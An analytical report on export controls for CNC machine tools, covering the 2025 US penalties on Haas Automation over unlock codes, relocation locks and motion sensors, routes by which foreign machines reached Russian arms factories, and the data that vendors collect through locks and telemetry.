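In January 2025 the US government penalized Haas Automation, which builds CNC mills and lathes in Oxnard, California, partly for issuing codes that kept its machines running. Haas agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, and $1,044,781 to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions. The United States had never before fined a CNC manufacturer over sanctions, according to Moiseienko in *US Penalizes an American Company with a First-Ever Fine*.

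OFAC (2025) listed 21 apparent violations between December 2019 and March 2022. They covered one machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven authorization codes, all for the benefit of "blocked" Russian companies, to which US companies may not provide funds, goods or services.

### Codes for machines bought on credit

The seven codes were what OFAC calls "financial unlock codes", which Haas uses to make sure that customers who buy in instalments pay in full. They had nothing to do with moving a machine. If a payment is overdue, the machine shuts down and stays off until the customer pays and someone enters a code. A customer who has paid the whole price gets a code of four to six characters that lets the machine run indefinitely.

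In the 2014 dispute over Mori Seiki's mills, commenters argued about whether makers used relocation locks against customers who fell behind on payments. Haas had a separate lock for that purpose.

The reason for the lock made little difference for sanctions. A machine with either kind of lock eventually needs something that only the vendor can supply, so the vendor is still involved in its use years after the sale. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*, the seven codes were for seven machines, which would otherwise have shut down. OFAC was more cautious there about the codes' effect, writing that they "potentially permitted" the machines to continue operating. It did not say what any of the machines made.

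### How blocked companies got the codes

Haas rarely deals directly with the owners of its machines. It sells through independent distributors, each with its own region. A customer who needs a part or a code asks the distributor, which orders it through Haas's web portal. From 2002, Abamet, a Russian company, was the distributor for Russia and Belarus.

Abamet requested all seven codes on behalf of five blocked companies. It got five codes through the portal and two directly from Haas employees. OFAC counted those two separately, so the portal probably issued the other five without anyone at Haas looking at the requests. Abamet obtained the last code on 22 March 2022, 19 days after Haas ended its contract and withdrew from Russia.

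Haas missed blocked customers in two ways. The more common was that it did not look closely enough at who owned them. A company is blocked if blocked owners hold at least 50 per cent of it, even if its own name is on no list. The one machine in the case went to a customer whose majority owner was itself majority-owned by a listed company, so searching the list for the customer's name would have found nothing. OFAC found this failure to check ownership closely enough for seven of the eight companies that received parts or codes.

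The eighth company was on the list under its own name. It made hydroacoustic (underwater sound) equipment and supplied the Russian navy. Haas failed to check it again before selling it spare parts.

Checking customers only once was a wider problem. BIS's *Order Relating to Haas Automation, Inc* covers 41 sales of parts to six Chinese and two Russian organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence for US goods. The parts, which included gearboxes and battery kits, were worth about $29,254 in total. Haas checked customers by hand when it first exported a machine to them or learned of a change of name or address, but it did not always check again when they ordered parts. Nearly all the machines had reached their owners before the government listed them, so a check at first export could not have identified those owners as listed.

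Some of the failures were more basic. Haas sent a machine to Beihang University in Beijing in 2011, ten years after the university was added to the Entity List. It later sent two shipments of parts to a Chinese naval electronics institute at an address that exactly matched the one on the list. Haas made three sales after it knew that BIS was looking into its export procedures. A 42nd violation concerned inaccurate export filings for Russia, some made after the invasion of Ukraine.

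In March 2023, before the settlements, PBS NewsHour reported allegations by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group, that Haas products were still reaching Russian companies through Abamet. According to Moiseienko, Haas replied that all its sales of machines to Russia had complied with export controls and sanctions. The settlements partly support that reply, since the Russian violations mostly concerned parts and codes, but OFAC identified one machine that Haas should not have sold. Haas admitted the conduct that BIS alleged, but its agreement with OFAC contains no admission or finding of fault.

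### What each code cost Haas

OFAC treated the codes far more severely than the spare parts. It classed the machine and all seven codes as "egregious" violations and the 13 orders of parts as "non-egregious". The penalty calculation started from the legal maximum of $368,136 for each egregious violation, but from a total of $40,000 for the 13 orders of parts, which were assessed on a much lower scale.

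These figures add up to $2,985,088. Haas paid 35 per cent of that, after OFAC weighed the harm done against the company's cooperation, clean record and improvements to compliance. OFAC did not divide the final sum between the violations, but applying the same 35 per cent to each group gives a reasonable estimate of how much Haas paid for the violations involving codes.

| What Haas supplied | Number | Starting penalty | Share of the settlement at 35 per cent |
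|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization codes | 7 | $2,576,952 | about $902,000 |
| CNC machine | 1 | $368,136 | about $129,000 |
| Orders of spare parts | 13 | $40,000 | $14,000 |

On this calculation, the codes account for 86 per cent of what Haas paid the Treasury, or about $129,000 per code, compared with about $1,100 per order of parts. But OFAC valued the machine and the parts at about $98,096 and gave the same total for all 21 transactions, so the codes added nothing to the value of the trade.

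The harsher treatment of the codes makes sense because a machine stops if the factory cannot get its code, whereas a factory that cannot get a gearbox from Haas may find one elsewhere or do without it for a while. OFAC wrote that the codes had enabled machines in "critical Russian industries" to operate, and counted this among the reasons for a higher penalty.

A vendor that can withhold a code can therefore be penalized for issuing it. OFAC's reasoning should apply equally to a code that restarts a machine after a move, because that code is also a service to the owner. However, Haas settled without contesting OFAC's view, so no court ruled on it. BIS brought no charge over codes, so the case leaves open whether issuing a code to a company that is on the Entity List but not under sanctions would break export-control rules.

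This liability could discourage makers from fitting locks. If Haas had sold its machines without a payment lock, seven of the 21 violations could not have happened, yet the machines would have kept running in the same factories. OFAC did not penalize anyone for selling a machine that needs no code, so a cautious maker might conclude that it is safer to give up control of its machines after the sale than to risk using that control carelessly.

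Each request for a code gives the vendor another chance to check the machine's owner, whereas an export licence offers only one, before shipment. Haas had seven such chances with blocked Russian companies and missed them all. A vendor can fix this by screening the owner, and the owner's owners, every time before a distributor can obtain a code. Haas has since bought a screening tool that covers ownership. It also promised OFAC that it would audit its distributors, train them every year and report on its compliance for five years. A new committee of executives from engineering, service, IT and legal meets weekly to deal with difficult export cases.

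### Checking a moved machine by phone

Haas now also fits some machines with a motion sensor, as several Japanese makers did years earlier. When the sensor trips, the control shows alarm 9191, "Machine Moved". In instructions dated November 2025, Haas explains how a customer can then use a phone to prove where the machine is.

The customer first contacts the distributor, which opens a work order and provides a code for the check. The customer logs in to the MyHaas app, selects "Geolocate" and types in the machine's serial number and the distributor's code. After reading a notice, the customer enters a name, and the app adds the email address of the account. The app then asks for three photographs:

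- the front of the building, with a company name, logo or address visible
- the front of the machine, where the control panel is
- the plate with the serial number

Haas reviews every submission before it makes any code for the machine available. The review typically takes one business day. If Haas approves the location, it notifies the distributor, who can then give the customer the code. Otherwise, its export compliance team asks the customer for more information or explains what to do next.

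This procedure is much cheaper than DMG MORI's, in which an employee has to travel to the machine. It should also be much quicker than the month that the Mori Seiki owner reportedly faced in 2014, although the one business day does not include the time a distributor needs to open the work order. Haas also has to decide whether to give the distributor the code. Abamet had obtained most of its codes from a web portal, apparently without such a decision.

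This evidence is weaker than a visit, though, because the building and the machine are photographed separately, and neither photograph shows that the machine is inside that building. An owner who had sold a mill abroad could photograph the old factory from the street, then point the phone at pictures of the mill sent by the new owner. A careful reviewer might notice, but only if they were looking for it.

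The word "geolocation" suggests that the app also sends the phone's position, which would make this trick harder if the reviewer compared that position with the address on file. Haas's instructions mention only the photographs and the typed details. The privacy notice of Haas Tooling, the company's tool shop, lists geolocation data among the sensitive personal data the shop may process, but does not connect this to the app. Software can also feed an app false coordinates.

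The person doing the check can use any MyHaas account, even one to which the machine is not registered. This is convenient for a workshop that has just bought a second-hand machine, but it means that the account is not evidence of who owns the machine. The check therefore relies heavily on the distributor, who decides whether to open a work order and is likely to know the customer. An honest distributor would find it odd if a customer in another region asked for help, but a dishonest one could supply the code for the check and help to stage the photographs.

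The photographs also would not have exposed the blocked owners in the OFAC case, because a Russian arms company could have sent Haas genuine pictures of its own factory. The check helps detect a machine that has gone somewhere else, but Haas still has to find out who controls the company at the address.

Haas also requires a location check before a distributor can install certain options on a machine already in use. It does not name the options or give a reason. The reason may be that an upgrade can change a machine's export status. A mill upgraded to move five axes at once may come under controls that did not apply when it left California, so it would make sense for Haas to check where the mill is before supplying the upgrade.

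### Five days without the sensor

A customer can use the same phone check to get a code that disables the motion sensor for five days. Haas does not explain what the code is for, but the obvious use is a planned move. An owner rearranging a workshop could get approval in advance and move the machine without setting off the alarm. This would address one of the main complaints of 2014, that machines would not run after their owners moved them for ordinary reasons.

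The drawback is that Haas checks the location before the move. A lorry that averages 60 kilometres an hour for ten hours a day covers 3,000 kilometres in five days, enough to cross several borders. When the sensor comes back on, it will detect only further movement. Haas could close this gap by requiring a second set of photographs after the move, but its instructions do not mention one.

An owner planning to smuggle a machine would still have to ask Haas for the code, leaving a name, an email address and a dated set of photographs. If the machine later turned up in a forbidden country, investigators could start from those records. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would matter less to a trader who intended to disappear.

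### When Haas introduced the sensor

Haas was already introducing some form of location control before it signed the settlements. In its 17 January 2025 release, OFAC wrote that the company "is also deploying tools to track a CNC machine's location" and to prevent moves without permission. The motion sensor is very probably one of these tools. Neither OFAC nor Haas says when the first of them was introduced. The phone instructions of November 2025 are marked Revision A, which suggests they were the first version, but distributors may have been checking locations in some other way before then.

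It is also unclear which models and markets get the motion sensor. Haas's installation guide for the UMC-400, a five-axis mill, includes an instruction for "machines equipped with motion sensors" (Haas, February 2026), so some UMC-400s evidently do not have one. Haas may fit the sensor according to the machine's destination, options or date of manufacture. A technician must roughly level the machine before switching the sensor on, and only distributors' staff can see the detailed procedure.

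Calling the sensor a remedial measure has some support. OFAC mentioned the tracking tools in a paragraph on Haas's response to the apparent violations, and treated that response as a reason to reduce the penalty. But Haas had started the work before the settlement, and OFAC did not make the sensor a condition. The compliance commitments in OFAC's agreement cover risk assessment, internal controls, audits and training in detail but do not mention it. BIS ordered two outside audits of the company's export compliance but did not require a sensor.

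Haas may have begun the work because of the investigation, the publicity over Russia in 2023 or a plan that predated both. The sensor addresses the risk of resale, whereas none of the failures OFAC described involved a machine that someone had moved. OFAC still gave Haas credit for the sensor, which gave makers a modest reason to fit such devices and works against the discouraging effect of penalties over authorization codes. The size of that credit is unknown because OFAC gave a single reduction for everything Haas had done.

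Haas's customers have said little publicly about the sensor. Their views would be useful because Haas sells desktop mills and small toolroom lathes as well as five-axis machines, so many of its customers have no connection to aerospace or defence. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that they accept the sensor, because the phone procedure is recent, some machines have no sensor, and an owner who never moves a machine may not know that it has one.

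## How foreign machine tools reached Russian arms factories

Russia imported between 70 and 90 per cent of its CNC equipment before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), a study by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch. After the invasion, the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan put metalworking machines on a common list of goods banned from export to Russia. Many of the machines that Russia's arms industry needed were already in the country, and others kept arriving through third countries. Some of these machines came from companies that fit relocation locks.

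### The Ukrainian database

In July 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, opened a public database of foreign equipment in Russian arms factories. By 17 November 2025 it listed 1,404 machine tools from 378 foreign companies at 170 plants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. Germany had the most companies on the list, with 101, followed by Taiwan with 46.

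The count had risen to 1,454 items at 181 enterprises by January 2026, according to OSINTukraine's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence lists dozens of foreign machine tools* (2026). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports that GUR added 66 on 8 April, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Identifies 60+ Foreign-Made Machines Used by Russia's Defense Sector* reports more than 60 added on 29 April. h.ua's *ГУР оприлюднило дані про 30 одиниць іноземного обладнання на російських заводах ракет* (2026) reports another 30 on 26 October. If GUR has removed nothing, the total is now at least 1,610.

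Not all of these are machine tools, because GUR also lists thermal chambers, an injection moulding machine and measuring instruments. The database includes only what GUR could find in factory videos, leasing contracts and Russian procurement documents. The tank maker Uralvagonzavod accounted for more than 260 items in September 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's largest tank manufacturer uses hundreds of units of foreign equipment* (2025), but other large factories may have just as many machines and have been filmed less.

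The Resource Centre wrote to 366 of the companies in the database, including Haas and the five makers that Watts and colleagues had named in 2009 as fitting relocation locks. Of these six, only DMG MORI replied.

One can't tell whether a machine tool's lock failed without knowing how the machine reached the factory. A Mazak in a Russian arms factory may have been built before Mazak introduced its lock, or Mazak may have sold it lawfully to a Russian customer who never moved it.

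### Machines bought before 2022

StateWatch estimates from the dates of GUR's videos and documents that more than 80 per cent of the machines in the database were probably in the factories before the full-scale invasion. The estimate could be too low, because a machine that first appears in a video from 2023 may have been there for ten years. It could also be too high, because factories have had more reason to hide their purchases since 2022, so recent arrivals may be missing.

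The makers' replies also support this. Several makers told the Resource Centre that they had sold the listed equipment before the invasion. But only 37 of the 366 companies replied, and companies with an innocent explanation had more reason to do so.

Not all of these sales involved diversion. GUR found a 2017 video of Okuma lathes and machining centres on the production lines of Kalashnikov, the arms manufacturer. If the export authorization named Kalashnikov as the end user, the machines were at their authorized location. In other cases, StateWatch says, exporters assumed that their machines would make car parts or household appliances. A relocation lock would not prevent arms production in either situation, as long as the machine stays where the vendor installed it.

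Spare parts give other countries more leverage over these machines than unlock codes do, because a factory that never moves its machines will still need new parts. *Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026) uses leaked documents from Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machinery dealer. Between 2024 and late 2025, Galika-Service had maintenance and parts contracts worth nearly $3 million with 87 companies, 51 of them in the defence sector. Kalashnikov was the largest customer, at nearly $800,000. An analyst told Yurchenko that the EU should target the consumables that keep the imported machines running.

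### Machines without locks

A diverted machine without a lock will run anywhere it has power, unless it needs an activation key or another code. DMG MORI's German machines had no locks until 2021, and StateWatch found that DMG MORI had made more of the machines in GUR's database than any other company.

DMG MORI also had a factory in Ulyanovsk. The company said it had withdrawn completely from Russia after the invasion, and it denied involvement in any later supplies. However, its own inquiry found that former employees of its Russian businesses had sold 122 machines and other items without permission. In February 2024 Vladimir Putin transferred the Ulyanovsk factory to the Russian state, and it has since resumed production for the arms industry. Export controls could no longer stop machines that were already in Russia from reaching arms factories.

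DMG MORI says it has fitted relocation locks as standard to all its machines worldwide since 1 January 2024, in a statement quoted in Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia's Defense Industry*. The company adds that it cannot track or control older machines without one.

Because of that date, some future discoveries of machines in Russia could test the lock. *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) traced machine tools from DMG MORI's factory in Pleszew, Poland, through Turkey to Russia. If such a machine was built in 2019, it could have run on arrival without anyone defeating a lock. If it was built in 2025 and is running in a Russian arms factory, somebody must have deceived the vendor or disabled the lock.

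Russian factories can also buy from Chinese makers, which METI's rules on locks do not bind. According to h.ua, the Votkinsk plant uses a Chinese five-axis machining centre to produce Iskander-M ballistic missiles. Many Chinese machines have foreign controllers. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* describes a Russian distributor that sells rebranded Chinese machines with Siemens and Fanuc controls to arms companies. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) reports similar sales by a German-Chinese manufacturer, and many of those machines also had Siemens controls. A German or Japanese lock cannot prevent such sales, because the lock is part of the machine, which the Chinese company builds. GUR has proposed restricting the supply of controllers to the Chinese makers concerned.

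### False end users

A smuggler may not need to defeat a lock if a company in another country can buy the machine openly and pose as its end user, because the vendor then supplies any unlock codes in good faith.

*War Machine* (Maggard, 2024), a report from the Washington research organization C4ADS, uses five case studies to show two forms of evasion in the supply of foreign machines to Russia after the invasion. In one, the Russian subsidiary of a foreign maker keeps obtaining its parent's products after the parent has supposedly left Russia. In the other, independent Russian distributors import new and used machines and parts. Brokers in third countries, chiefly China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, supply both the subsidiaries and the distributors. The brokers can also buy second-hand machines from resellers, which makes it harder for a maker to know who has its product.

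Ten of the sixteen companies in the case studies were already under sanctions when the study came out in June 2024. C4ADS later corrected its finding that a Turkish company belonged to a network of related firms. The company had shipped goods to the Russian subsidiary of a foreign toolmaker but operated independently of the network.

In an earlier investigation, published in February 2024, analysts searched Russian trade records for CNC machines made in the European Union but sent from Turkey (C4ADS, 2024). One Turkish company, Jacbac, appeared to have sent at least 24 such shipments between September 2022 and December 2023. Several contained machines recorded as new.

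Turkish records showed no clear imports by Jacbac, so the analysts turned to company registers. There they found a second Turkish company, Mertege, with the same sole shareholder. Mertege had imported at least nine cargoes of machine tools from Germany and Sweden. The analysts then compared the dates, weights and descriptions of the two companies' shipments.

One likely match was a five-axis machining centre made by Hermle, a German company:

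- On 19 June 2023 Mertege imported a Hermle machine from a third-party supplier in Germany, with a weight of 8,735 kilograms and a price of €124,500.
- On 26 June Jacbac exported a five-axis machine of 8,500 kilograms to Avbis, a Russian company, for €142,000. The Turkish record gave the destination as Kazakhstan.
- On 7 July Avbis imported a new Hermle machine of 8,240 kilograms from Jacbac. The Russian record gave its value as $654,350.

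C4ADS did not claim to have proved that these were the same machine. The weights differ by up to 495 kilograms, and the price more than quadrupled between the Turkish and Russian records. But the timing and the companies are consistent with there being one machine, and packing or accessories could explain the difference in weight.

If it was one machine, it spent only a week in Turkey, hardly long enough to install and use it. DMG MORI sends someone to the declared factory before releasing the first code, and a vendor that did the same here would probably have found no machine. If the vendor relied on paperwork instead, it could have sent the code to Turkey and never learned that the machine was in Russia.

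Sellers can be deceived in the same way. *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, describes how the Spanish dealer Vanto Machines sold a used Schaublin machine to a Turkish buyer. The buyer hired a Polish company to collect it, and Vanto received confirmation that it had reached Turkey. According to customs data, a Schaublin from a Spanish dealer entered Russia in March 2023. Vanto's representative suspected the Turkish client of making a false declaration. The confirmation may still have been genuine, because the machine could have reached Turkey before being sent on to Russia.

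GUR says that Russian arms companies often lease equipment instead of buying it, which can also conceal the end user (ArmyInform, *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools*, 2026). The vendor may know about the leasing company but not the factory.

In January 2026, GUR asked makers to track their equipment continuously. In April, it called for mandatory GPS trackers, without which a machine would not work, and for inspections at the declared sites.

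### The order a supplier would decline

A second IStories investigation, published in June 2024, provides the most direct evidence that location controls discourage smugglers. An IStories journalist posed as a client and contacted Dalkos, a Russian supplier of imported machinery. Its customers included Uralvagonzavod and the Obukhov plant, which makes air defence systems.

A Dalkos employee said the company arranged "fictitious sales" to a neighbouring country. An intermediary there sent documents to the Western maker. If the maker believed them, it sent back the machine's specifications, including whether the machine had GPS tracking. The intermediary then bought the machine and its activation keys, and Dalkos took the machine to Russia and started it up at the client's factory.

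The employee said that if Dalkos knew a machine had location tracking, it would tell the client at the outset that it could not deliver the machine. The maker would see that the machine was on its way to Russia, and Dalkos would not be able to activate it.

This is only one employee talking to a supposed customer, but it is better evidence than most sales talk because the employee had reason to exaggerate what Dalkos could deliver and instead described an order it would turn down. The employee also boasted of importing 4.5 billion roubles' worth of equipment and components in 2023, and IStories found that the company's revenue that year was about 4.4 billion.

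However, this evidence concerns GPS tracking. Dalkos feared that the maker would see where the machine was, which a motion sensor does not reveal. Whether Dalkos would also turn down a machine with a relocation lock probably depends on how carefully the maker checks requests for unlock codes.

The activation keys were less of an obstacle. Once a maker has issued a key to a buyer it believes is in Turkey or Kazakhstan, it cannot control where the buyer uses the machine, unless the machine locks again when moved. For technical help afterwards, the Russian factory reported a fault to Dalkos, which passed it to the intermediary, which asked the maker. The employee warned the client never to contact the maker directly, since that would expose the intermediary.

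Dalkos could also offer its client a different machine. Declining an order keeps one tracked machine out of Russia, but the factory may get an equivalent from a maker that does not track its products. Tracking does more good when nearly all equivalent machines have it, which is one argument for requiring every maker to include it.

### What it costs to disable tracking

The same employee said that some of Dalkos's very rich clients had found specialists who could disable GPS trackers. IStories then found a machine tool modernization company that promised to disable them for 500,000 to 1,000,000 roubles (about $5,600 to $11,200). Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions*, which summarizes the investigation, also says that some Russian buyers turn to such specialists.

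IStories did not hire the company, so this is a quote for work the company may not be able to do. It can still be compared with the prices of the machines themselves. The Hermle machine left Turkey at €142,000, or about $155,000 at the time, and entered Russia at $654,350, although nothing in C4ADS's account suggests that it had a tracker. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia received more than 10,000 CNC machines from companies in the European Union between January 2023 and July 2024, worth more than $403 million, or about $40,000 each on average.

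| Price of the machine | Lower fee ($5,600) as a share of the price | Higher fee ($11,200) as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (average machine from an EU company) | 14% | 28% |
| $155,000 (Hermle, leaving Turkey) | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| $654,350 (Hermle, entering Russia) | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The removal fee is a serious expense for a cheap lathe, and a buyer would probably look for one without a tracker, but the fee is small for an expensive five-axis machine. If the two Hermle prices are for the same machine and both are accurate, they differ by about $500,000, or some 45 times the higher fee, so the seller could easily have paid for the removal.

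Besides paying the fee, the buyer takes the risk that tampering might damage the machine or leave it unable to run. If that happened one time in ten, the expected loss on a machine worth $654,350 would be about $65,000, nearly six times the higher fee. The buyer could hardly ask the maker to repair it. These risks may be why Dalkos preferred to decline such orders although specialists were available, and why the employee associated tampering with very rich clients.

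The quoted fee applies to a GPS tracker. IStories gave no price for defeating a relocation lock, which may be easier or harder depending on the design, and a maker could make it more expensive by improving the lock. Nobody has published a case in which investigators examined a machine in a Russian arms factory and found its lock disabled. Tampering is plausible, and apparently for sale, but the share of machines in GUR's database that were tampered with is unknown.

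### Why there is no failure rate

Calculating how often relocation locks fail would mean dividing the number of locked machines that someone diverted and got running by the number that someone diverted or would have diverted without the lock. Neither number is available.

Nobody has published how many of the machines in Russian arms factories have locks. GUR's total of 1,610 includes machines that never had one, machines that Russian factories bought lawfully and never moved, and equipment other than machine tools, so it can't be used to calculate how often the locks failed.

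The successes are even harder to count. When Dalkos turns down an order because of tracking, or a trader reads about the lock and never places one, there is no shipment for customs to record. Suppose investigators found ten machines fitted with the lock running in arms factories. The failure rate would be 50 per cent if the locks had stopped or discouraged ten other diversions, but 1 per cent if they had stopped or discouraged 990. The investigators could not tell which rate was right from those ten machines alone.

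Trade figures can't show the effect of DMG MORI's lock either. According to The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*, Russia's imports of restricted industrial goods fell from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, the year DMG MORI made the lock standard worldwide. But The Insider attributes the fall to sanctions, and the figures cover far more than machine tools, including electronics.

The size of the trade is uncertain. IStories counted at least 6.4 billion roubles (roughly $75 million) of CNC machines and components in 2023, while UNITED24 Media reported more than $4 billion of machine tools over 19 months. Much of the gap arises because IStories started from a list of makers whose machines had appeared in missile factories, while UNITED24 Media included suppliers from across Asia. Kamil Galeev, whose research group Rhodus drew up the list, told IStories that the true figure was probably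 much larger than 6.4 billion roubles, because importers misclassify goods and records of trade through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are poor.

With the serial number of a machine in Russia, DMG MORI or Mazak could check whether it left the factory with a lock, where it was supposed to be and when anyone last asked for a code to unlock it. These checks would show whether any machines with locks are running in Russian arms factories and whether the maker had approved the move. The makers could also publish how many requests for codes they refuse, though that count would leave out smugglers who never asked for one.

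## What vendors learn from locks and from remote monitoring

When a machine turns up in a factory that isn't allowed to have it, its maker can look for its history in the records the relocation lock creates each time someone installs the machine or restarts it after a move. The maker may also have telemetry, which is operating data, such as alarms and running hours, that many newer machines send to the vendor or another remote party. A lock can work without telemetry, and telemetry can reveal far more about the owner's business, but people easily confuse the two because both give the vendor information about a machine it has already sold.

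### What a lock records

Vendors learn only a few details from a lock. Haas gets the serial number, the customer's name and email address, and three photographs, while DMG MORI gets the site's coordinates and the visiting employee's name. Citizen and Mazak learn at least that a machine has moved and who is asking for a code.

None of these makers describes a lock that reports continuously. DMG MORI comes closest, writing that "continuous monitoring and control after export is important", but the checks it describes happen only at installation and after a move. Under Haas's published procedure, Haas receives nothing until a customer opens the app, although the tracking tools that OFAC mentioned in the Haas case sound continuous.

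The vendor learns little from a lock about what the factory makes. It usually already knows the address from the original sale. It may find out that a workshop has moved or that a second-hand machine has a new owner, which its sales staff could find useful. A photograph of the front of a Haas machine might show a part or a drawing, but the customer can clear those away first. A visiting DMG MORI employee might see more of the shop floor, though no more than a repair engineer would.

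### What a machine shop keeps secret

A shop's most sensitive file is usually the part program. It contains the cutter's path, so a competent engineer can work out much of the part's shape. It also contains the order of operations and the cutting speeds, which the shop may have spent weeks refining. The design often belongs to the shop's customer, who may have supplied it under a confidentiality agreement.

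Times and quantities are sensitive too, because they reveal costs. DMG MORI (2026) lists the data that its machines send, with an example value for each item, including a program that runs for 52 minutes and 36 seconds and a target of 50 parts. If each run makes one part, the order takes about 44 hours of machine time. At an assumed €100 an hour, the machining costs about €88 a part. A customer paying €150 a part could use that estimate to negotiate a lower price, and a rival could use it to decide what to bid.

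Even a file or folder name can reveal who a shop's customer is or which part it is making. DMG MORI's example is a program called "op10" in a folder called "j12345", which looks like the first operation of a numbered job. Many shops would put the customer's name or part number there instead.

### DMG MORI's mobile connection

DMG MORI's list is part of the August 2026 version of its data terms for machines installed in the European Union. Each machine comes with a mobile connection already switched on, and the customer consents to it by signing the purchase contract. While the machine is operating, it sends data to a cloud service run by a DMG MORI subsidiary in Germany.

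The list's 38 items include the serial number, alarms in plain text, running hours, power consumption, spindle vibration, the tool in use and how long it has been cutting. They also include the names of the program and the workpiece, the running time and the part counts, but not the program itself or the machine's coordinates. DMG MORI could not reproduce a part from the listed items, but it could work out in detail how busy a factory is and how long each job takes. One item, "log files", is open-ended and could contain more.

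DMG MORI may use the data for maintenance, product development, advertising and sales offers. Between DMG MORI and the customer, all rights to the data belong to DMG MORI. It may share non-personal data with other companies in its group and with its service providers, who may use it only to support DMG MORI's services and their development. To share it with anyone else, DMG MORI needs the customer's written consent. The stated purposes do not include export control, so on this wording DMG MORI would presumably need the customer's consent to give the data to a licensing authority, unless a law compelled it.

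DMG MORI promises to keep confidential any trade secrets and "process sequences" it learns from the data, which implies that the data may contain some. But the customer must promise that the data doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. If a shop's own customer has forbidden it to disclose anything about a job, the shop might therefore have to choose its file names carefully or turn the connection off.

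An EU customer can now tell DMG MORI to stop the data transmission at any time, without giving a reason, and DMG MORI must do so within 14 days. It may keep using the data it already has unless the customer expressly asks it to delete them.

This right is recent. In July 2025, DMG MORI (2025) let customers end the agreement only for good cause or, once the machine had been in service for five years, with three months' notice. It could also collect new kinds of data after merely informing the customer. By May 2026, DMG MORI (2026) had added the right to object and let customers refuse new kinds of data without affecting the machine's basic functions, but the terms had a blank placeholder where the address for such refusals should have been. By August, the separate right to refuse new data was gone, leaving a general rule that customers have 14 days to object to a change in the terms and that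 silence counts as approval.

The most likely reason for the new rights is the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and which DMG MORI cites in its 2026 terms. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* lists industrial machines among the connected products the law covers. Makers must give users their machine data free of charge and may not impose unfair terms on its use, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. Customers may also have complained, but the change is weak evidence that they did.

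### Mazak's subscription

Mazak sells its monitoring service, iCONNECT M2M ("Machine to Mazak"), as an optional subscription. Its British website lists the service as free for the first 12 months and £50 a month per machine after that. The customer gets a live view of the machine's status, a history of its use and alarms, remote diagnosis by Mazak's staff and daily backups of the CNC.

Mazak's backup may be more sensitive than anything on DMG MORI's list. According to MTD magazine's *CRA regulation* (2026), it lets a factory restore its machines quickly after a security incident. Mazak does not list the backup's contents, but a backup for this purpose would probably include the part programs stored on the machine.

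Mazak promises that "you and only you" can access the machine data. This may mean only that other customers and outsiders cannot see the data, because Mazak's engineers could not diagnose a fault remotely without seeing some of it. Mazak's *Security and Technical Information* (2022) describes an encrypted link from a router at the machine to a cloud server in London, which Mazak's staff install and maintain remotely. The staff reach customers' machines from a separate network with restricted access.

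The subscription is optional, but a Mazak manager told MTD magazine that all machines ordered from January 2026 would come with the router, ahead of EU cybersecurity rules that take effect in 2027. Mazak does not say whether the router sends the company any data when the customer has no subscription.

### The files that Haas customers send

Haas receives diagnostic data from a machine only if the customer sends it. In Haas's instructions, the customer copies a file onto a USB stick, loads it into the machine's control and arms the data collection. The customer then runs the program that has been causing the alarm, and the control saves a recording when the alarm goes off. The customer submits that recording to Haas with an error report.

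One type of these recordings captures the machine's position to help explain a suspected collision, and a series of positions traces part of the cutter's path. DMG MORI's list has no equivalent. One file from a Haas customer may therefore reveal more about a part's shape than everything a DMG MORI machine sends in a year, but the customer decides whether to send it.

Haas machines can also supply data continuously to software on the factory's own network, and Haas need not be involved. The machines support MTConnect, a standard way for programs to request a machine's current readings, and a separate query system that the owner switches on in the settings. Outside companies can collect data the same way, and MachineMetrics' *Haas Connectivity Guide* describes how its monitoring service connects.

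Haas has its own monitoring application, HaasConnect, which Tooling U covers in its training course *CNC Controls*. The terms for its data are less clear than DMG MORI's. In its customer privacy notice, Haas (2021) covers personal information, including information about a person's use of its products, but does not mention program names, alarms or running hours.

The table compares what each vendor receives, leaving out HaasConnect. "Not listed" means the vendor does not mention the item, which is weaker than a promise not to collect it.

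| Data | DMG MORI lock | Haas lock | DMG MORI monitoring (EU) | Mazak iCONNECT M2M | Haas diagnostic files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | GPS coordinates | Photograph of the building | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Person involved | Visiting employee's name | Customer's name and email address | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Alarms | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | The alarm under investigation |
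| Running time or usage | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Program name | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Program duration and part counts | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Part program | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Probably, in backups | Not listed |
| Axis positions or motor loads | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, depending on the file |
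| When the vendor gets it | Installation and moves | Moves and some upgrades | While the machine operates | While connected | When the customer sends it |
| Customer's choice | Comes with the machine | Comes with some machines | On by default; customer can object | Optional subscription | Customer sends each file |

### Whether telemetry could reveal diversion

DMG MORI's monitoring data contains clues to a machine's location, though not the location itself. One of the 38 items is the display language. If a machine sold to a Turkish company started reporting Russian, the vendor might reasonably ask why. The EU terms would not cover that machine, but it might well send similar data. The mobile connection is a better clue. The machine has to register with a nearby mast to connect, so the network operator knows roughly where it is. The company that supplies the SIM card can normally tell at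 least which country's network the machine is using.

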